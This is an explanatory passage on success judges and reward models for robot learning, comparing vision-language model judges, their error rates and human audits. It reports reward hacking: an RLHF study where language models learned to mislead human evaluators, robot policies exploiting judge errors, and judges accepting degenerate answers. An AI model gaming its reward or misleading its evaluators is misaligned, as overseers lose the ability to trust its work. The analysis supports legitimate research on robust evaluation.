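A person can read the final image correctly and still miss a problem. For example, the arm might knock a glass off the table on its way to the coaster, and the glass might fall outside the camera's view. The final image would still show a mug on a coaster, so "yes" would be the right answer. The log-probability reward favours early success, which makes such accidents more likely if the fastest path passes close to the glass.

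Someone standing in the room could answer "no" whenever a glass breaks, but a classifier that receives only the final image can't use this information. If half of the otherwise successful pushes break a glass and the final images look alike, the classifier minimizes its loss by returning 0.5 for all of them. Careful and careless pushes then earn the same reward, −0.69, so the robot doesn't learn to avoid breaking the glass.

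Large reward models also miss some of what matters. *Robometer* acknowledges that its model doesn't measure contact forces or the stability of a grasp, so it may miss problems with either until something visibly goes wrong. Its original training also didn't cover safety-critical states, and the paper suggests adding a separate output trained on safety labels.

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

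The ball-grasping case is a single anecdote, but an experiment with language models measured the same effect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward based on human judgements. People judged the model's answers before and after this training. Their approval rose by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3% in programming, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

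After training, people were also more confident that wrong answers were correct. In the question-answering task, they labelled more incorrect arguments as correct with 100% confidence. In the programming task, the increase was mainly in incorrect programs that they labelled as correct with 75% confidence.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the imperfect training reward with a more accurate one. This time correctness did improve, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from errors in the reward, which training amplified, and not from reinforcement learning itself.

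The effect is probably smaller for simple robot tasks, because most people can tell whether a mug is on a coaster. It is harder to judge a wrong answer that includes a persuasive argument, or to check a program. The risk is greater for robot tasks where success is hard to see, as when a dashboard clip looks closed but hasn't latched.

### Giving the judge more to see

One remedy is to show the judge the whole attempt. The best evidence for this comes from a model rather than from people. *RoboJev* (Josef Chen, 2026) presents an open model that estimates the probability of success from a task instruction and images of the attempt. On attempts from laboratories and robots outside its robot-specific training data, the model ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time when given ten images spread over the attempt, and 78% of the time when given only the final image. The ten-image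 version also received a final image from any extra cameras, which may explain part of the gain.

Even a whole video doesn't always show whether a robot succeeded. For the same project, one person labelled 200 clips of robot attempts that hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and found 65 of them ambiguous. If the labeller could only answer yes or no, nearly a third of the labels would have been guesses. A "can't tell" button would keep these guesses out of the training data, but the methods of 2018 and 2019 didn't have one.

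More cameras should reduce labeling errors that depend on the viewing angle, such as the false grasp. Many newer systems use several views, but none of the experiments here tests this by changing only the number of cameras and measuring how often people label correctly. The white lines added in 2017 addressed the same problem by providing depth cues in a single view.

A third remedy is to wait before judging. A loosely held part can look secure until it falls a few seconds later. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of NVIDIA models for labelling robot data, one of which grades every half-second of an attempt afterwards. It reads 16 seconds of video at a time and discards its labels for the last four unless the attempt ends there, because later images may reveal a mistake. Some checks take even longer. In HIL-SERL, the researchers switched on the motherboard their robot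 had assembled, which tested connections that no camera could inspect.

Late answers are still useful to a learner that recomputes its stored rewards, as RAQ does, because a "no" that arrives an hour later can lower the reward for the earlier attempt. There is little other evidence for waiting, since Leng and colleagues don't compare delayed labels with immediate ones, and the motherboard test came after training.

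### How a vision-language model gives a verdict

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers have three main ways to turn such a model into a judge of success.

The simplest way to get a judgment of success from a model is to have it write a score. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to score a video of the whole attempt against its instruction, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement.

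Robometer has a *success head*, a small extra network that reads the model's internal state after each image and returns a probability of success. It is trained much like the classifiers in earlier sections, with cross-entropy loss and a label for every image. In a successful demonstration, only the last image counts as a success. Because some operators kept recording after they had finished, the researchers looked at ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended.

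The third way uses the probability of a particular answer. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, give an ordinary vision-language model a video and a statement that the robot completes the task, and ask whether the statement is true. The reward is

r = log p("True" | video, instruction)

This has the same form as the reward that Fu and colleagues used in 2018, but it doesn't involve training a classifier. The researchers chose "True" over "Yes" because its probability differed most between successes and failures.

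The resulting score isn't a reliable probability of success. On 150 successful attempts, the average reward was −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of 0.19. With an instruction from a different task, the average fell to −5.04, or a probability of 0.006. The score does depend on the instruction, but a fixed threshold such as PAKT's 0.85 would reject most of these successes.

RoboJev uses two tokens. If z₁ and z₀ are the model's raw scores for "true" and "false", then, leaving out two small corrections,

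p(success) = exp(z₁/T) / ( exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₀/T) )

The constant T adjusts the model's confidence to fit a set of labelled attempts. With the released value, T = 0.9, a lead of 2 for "true" gives a probability of 0.90.

### RoboReward against a human judge

Lee and colleagues ran the most useful comparison between human and model judges. A real robot arm started from a policy that seldom succeeded and practised for 6,000 steps on each of two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. It received a reward only at the end of each attempt, either from a person, who gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, or from one of two models, RoboReward or Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave a score from 1 to 5. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

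| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward's gains over the starting policy are much too large to be luck. Its shortfall against the person is less certain, because two equally good policies, tested 20 times each, would show a gap as large as 75% against 50% about one time in five.

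RoboReward saved fewer labels than one might expect. An attempt lasted at most 70 steps, so 6,000 steps contained at least 86 attempts, each needing one label. This is close to the 105 to 155 labels that VICE-RAQ used per task. At four seconds each, 86 labels take about six minutes. RoboReward saves more work by not needing a person to watch every attempt, although someone still has to put the monkey back between attempts.

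Gemini's mistakes were easy for a person to see. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel. When the researchers requested a detailed description of the first video, Gemini described fingers closing around the handle and a pull, neither of which the video clearly showed. The model seems to have added what usually happens in such an attempt.

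### Should the model answer yes or no at all?

Lee and colleagues chose a five-point scale because of an experiment on three simulated tasks. They trained the same kind of model to predict either plain success or progress, and trained policies on each prediction. Policies trained on predicted success did markedly worse than those trained on predicted progress, which did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true success signal.

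That true signal was itself binary, so the trouble came from having a model predict yes-or-no rewards, not from the yes-or-no format. One likely reason is that a wrong score on a progress scale is often off by one point out of five, while a wrong "yes" gives a failure the full reward.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, argue the opposite. They think that vision-language models are better at answering questions than at producing precise scores, so the reward should come from a yes-or-no question. Their system, VLMeg, takes care over what it shows the model:

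1. The researchers adapt a video generator to the task with three to five videos of success. Given the first camera image of a new attempt, it produces a video of the task going well.
2. During the attempt, a small network compares each camera image with the later part of that video.
3. If no image is similar enough, the attempt gets no success reward, and the system doesn't consult the judge.
4. Otherwise, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 receives the instruction, the first image, the most similar image and the last image of the generated video. It answers 1 for success or 0 for failure.
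5. The system adds this answer to a second reward, which encourages the robot to follow the generated video.

Step 4 resembles RAQ's query rule, with a model in place of the person. Both select the image that looks most like success, but VLMeg does this once per promising attempt.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of images. In a test on closing a tap, it judged 42% of cases correctly without reference images and 100% with them. In another test, it judged every case correctly when the arm was in a similar position to the one in the reference video. When the position was very different, it recognised only 20% of successes and 80% of failures, which is no better than guessing. Training also went worse when the system always used the last image of an attempt, which agrees with RoboJev's poor results from a single final image.

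VLMeg outperformed several trained reward models, including RoboReward and Robometer, on 12 simulated tasks that the robot learned from scratch. This doesn't prove that yes-or-no questions are better than progress scores, because VLMeg also had its second reward, and without it the robot learned slowly. The two groups also tested different situations, since Lee and colleagues started from policies that had already learned something about the task.

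On a real robot arm, VLMeg's answer replaced the key that a person would otherwise press to confirm success. The robot learned to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube in 30,000 steps per task. People still took over when the robot needed help, though less often as it improved. The image the system selects can come from any moment in the attempt, so a cube that balances briefly and then falls could still count as stacked.

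### What rivals found

Most evidence about these judges comes from their developers or from developers of a competing model. The two sources often disagree.

| Model | In its own paper | In a competitor's paper |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | Raised success from 5% to 50% and from 10% to 80% | *Robometer*: raised success from 20% to 55% on one task and left it at 20% on another |
| Robometer | Raised success from 20% to 85% and from 20% to 70% | *TOPReward*: slightly worse at telling successes from failures |
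| TOPReward | Score closely followed the order of the images (correlation of 0.87 and 0.94) | *Robometer*: correlation of only 0.42 and 0.40 |

According to *Robometer*, RoboReward did worse because it often gave top marks when the robot handled the wrong object. The system treated those scores as success, ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. But the comparison used the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward, while Lee and colleagues trained their real robot with the larger one. It also used RoboReward's score to decide when to end an attempt, although Lee and colleagues had designed the model to judge complete attempts.

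Liu and colleagues, who also had a competing method, report that RoboReward had trouble telling near-successes from successes on their real robot arm. People had to keep intervening, and the success rate didn't rise reliably.

Chen and colleagues tested success detection on 279 recorded attempts, 150 successful and 129 failed. They scored each attempt by adding the growth in the model's preference for "True" over "False" during the video to its preference for "Yes" over "No" after the whole video. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 93.9% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model and 96.5% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Robometer's success head reached 93.0%. With so few attempts, the gap between 93.0% and 93.9% is well within the margin of error, but the smaller model did as well as Robometer without being trained as a reward, whereas Robometer was trained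 on a million recordings.

TOPReward's two sets of correlations are harder to reconcile, because both papers used an 8-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3-VL family. However, the papers used different videos and slightly different measures of correlation. Chen and colleagues also found that putting the question in a chat format can make the scores much worse, so a small difference in set-up could explain some of the gap.

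### The judges of October 2026

RoboJev and FLORA are newer and mostly more accurate, but their results also vary with the test. RoboJev was right 95.2% of the time, with successes and failures weighted equally, on new recordings from a type of robot it had trained on. On robots and laboratories outside its robot-specific training data, this fell to 78.2%. The model it started from scored 79.4% on the same test, so the extra training on robot videos did not measurably help in unfamiliar settings.

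These accuracies have very different consequences early and late in training. The table gives the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are correct, assuming the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures.

| Robot's true success rate | Judge right 95.2% of the time | Judge right 78.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 69% | 28% |
| 50% | 95% | 78% |

When the robot succeeds in 1% of its attempts, most rewards from either judge go to failures, even before the policy starts to exploit the judge's errors. Such judges are therefore better suited to improving a policy that already succeeds fairly often. This is also a reason for VLMeg's rule of skipping unpromising attempts.

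FLORA's reward model has the lowest published error on the benchmark that Lee and colleagues built from 2,831 recorded attempts. Its score differs from the reference label by an average of 0.40 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.55 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, and 0.67 for RoboReward. On a different test, which involved ranking attempts by quality, Leng and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra did clearly better than their own model.

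A judge's average error doesn't show whether its mistakes are small or large, and the large ones matter most for a reward. A judge that is one point off on 40% of attempts has an average error of 0.4. So does a judge that gives 10% of attempts a 5 instead of a 1 and scores the rest correctly. The first judge's mistakes might slow learning a little, but the second judge's mistakes reward the policy for failed attempts.

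FLORA can also identify when something goes wrong. On 40 recordings that people had labelled in half-second steps, it found 53.3% of the failure steps. None of the other models found more than 11.7%, and GPT-6 Astra found none. However, FLORA also marked about 11% of normal steps as failures. In a recording with 100 normal steps and two failure steps, it would raise about 12 alarms, and one would be right. That may be acceptable for choosing which recordings a person should review, but a training penalty based on these alarms would be noisy.

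### Does a good score on recordings survive training?

Recorded attempts come from policies that never trained on the judge's scores, so the judge may be less accurate on attempts from a policy that has learned to exploit its errors.

Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks using reward models of different accuracy. They found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recordings and the eventual performance of the policy trained with it. This is evidence that accuracy on recordings is a useful way to choose between reward models. But most of the reward models were the same model at different stages of training, and a correlation with overall success can't show which failures became more common.

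In the *CriticHack* experiments described earlier, which did track each kind of failure, training on Robometer's scores increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a policy trained on the larger version of RoboReward, so the problem isn't specific to one model or training method.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a policy trained to assemble a nut received all its reward from a general vision-language model, with no extra guidance. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but true success stayed at zero.

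Whether a policy exploits a flaw in the judge depends on both whether the judge accepts the relevant behaviour and how often the policy produces it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies this in language models that learn to reason. Earlier work had found that some judges accept a lone opening bracket as a correct answer, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. But a policy can only learn such a response if it sometimes produces one. Of 174,760 responses from the untrained policy, only 19 (about one in 9,200) matched any of the 14 kinds of flaw the researchers tracked.

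The study therefore measures, before training, how often the judge accepts each flaw and how often the policy produces it. The judge then supplies the only reward, while a separate checker with the right answers records what happens. In one set of runs, the researchers keep the judge the same and vary how often the policy initially produces each flaw, which separates the effects of the two rates.

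A judge that works well on a real robot may fail in a simulator, where the policy makes many more attempts and is more likely to encounter the judge's rare errors. Suppose a robot opens the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts, and the judge accepts half of these. The robot will receive about 21 false rewards in 300 attempts. Suppose the judge also accepts every image in which the arm covers the camera, which happens once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of this happening at least once in 300 attempts is about 3%, but in a simulator that runs a million attempts, it would happen about 100 times.

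Knowing which mistake will spread also allows a targeted fix. Luo and colleagues re-rendered each attempt with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, then scored it again. If the robot had opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images would show the upper drawer closed, so the robot would get no credit for opening it. This removed the increase in wrong-object failures on both simulated tasks and on the real robot, and required no new labels. It wouldn't help with failures that involve the right object, such as a monkey still hanging above the towel.

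Neither RoboJev nor TOPReward was tested this way in its own paper. Josef Chen states that he didn't use RoboJev to train a policy. Chen and colleagues used TOPReward only to weight the steps in a set of demonstrations. This improved results on all six real-robot tasks, but the robot never practised to raise the score, so it had no chance to exploit it.

### What the person still does

Someone still has to decide what counts as success. In one of FLORA's test videos, the robot was supposed to knock a bottle off a table but only tipped it over. The reference label was 3 out of 5, and GPT-6 Astra gave 1. Which score is better depends on whether the user values partial progress. FLORA lets users specify how much partial progress counts in a *rubric*, a list of steps with the credit available for each. On 40 attempts that people had graded with such rubrics, FLORA's scores were closer to the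 human grades than those of nine out of ten general-purpose models.

People also supply much of the training data, though models are taking over part of the work. NVIDIA's annotators labelled the quality of robot actions for FLORA. Lee and colleagues had plenty of successful demonstrations but few failures, so they used language models to write instructions that a given video doesn't fulfil, and cut other videos short. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 on the whole benchmark, but hardly changed on the part with natural failures and human scores. Artificial failures therefore helped mostly on tests that contained them, and it is less clear how much they help with a robot's own mistakes.

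For RoboJev, two of OpenAI's models labelled about a fifth of the training episodes. The pipeline kept a label only if both models were highly confident and agreed, and dropped it if a third model, from Anthropic, had labelled the episode and disagreed. Like other forms of voting, this doesn't catch errors that all the models share. If a camera angle misleads them in the same way, they agree, and the wrong label enters the training data with high confidence.

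The person's last job is to audit the judge, and this works only if the audit is independent. For their benchmark, Lee and colleagues had one person check each label, but the screen showed GPT-5 mini's explanation of why the label was right. People may have accepted some labels because the explanation was convincing. GPT-5 mini had also filtered the labels beforehand, which may have inflated its own score. It came second out of 22 models overall, well ahead of an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, but did slightly worse than that model on the part of the benchmark where people had given the original scores.

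A useful audit concentrates on attempts that the judge has accepted, because only those can be false positives. If a person checks 50 of them and finds no mistakes, the true share of false successes could still be as high as 6%. The person should also count each kind of mistake separately, since Robometer had a good average but performed near chance when the robot used the wrong drawer. The audit has to continue during training and use views or physical checks that the judge doesn't use, because otherwise the same evidence may mislead both the person and the judge.
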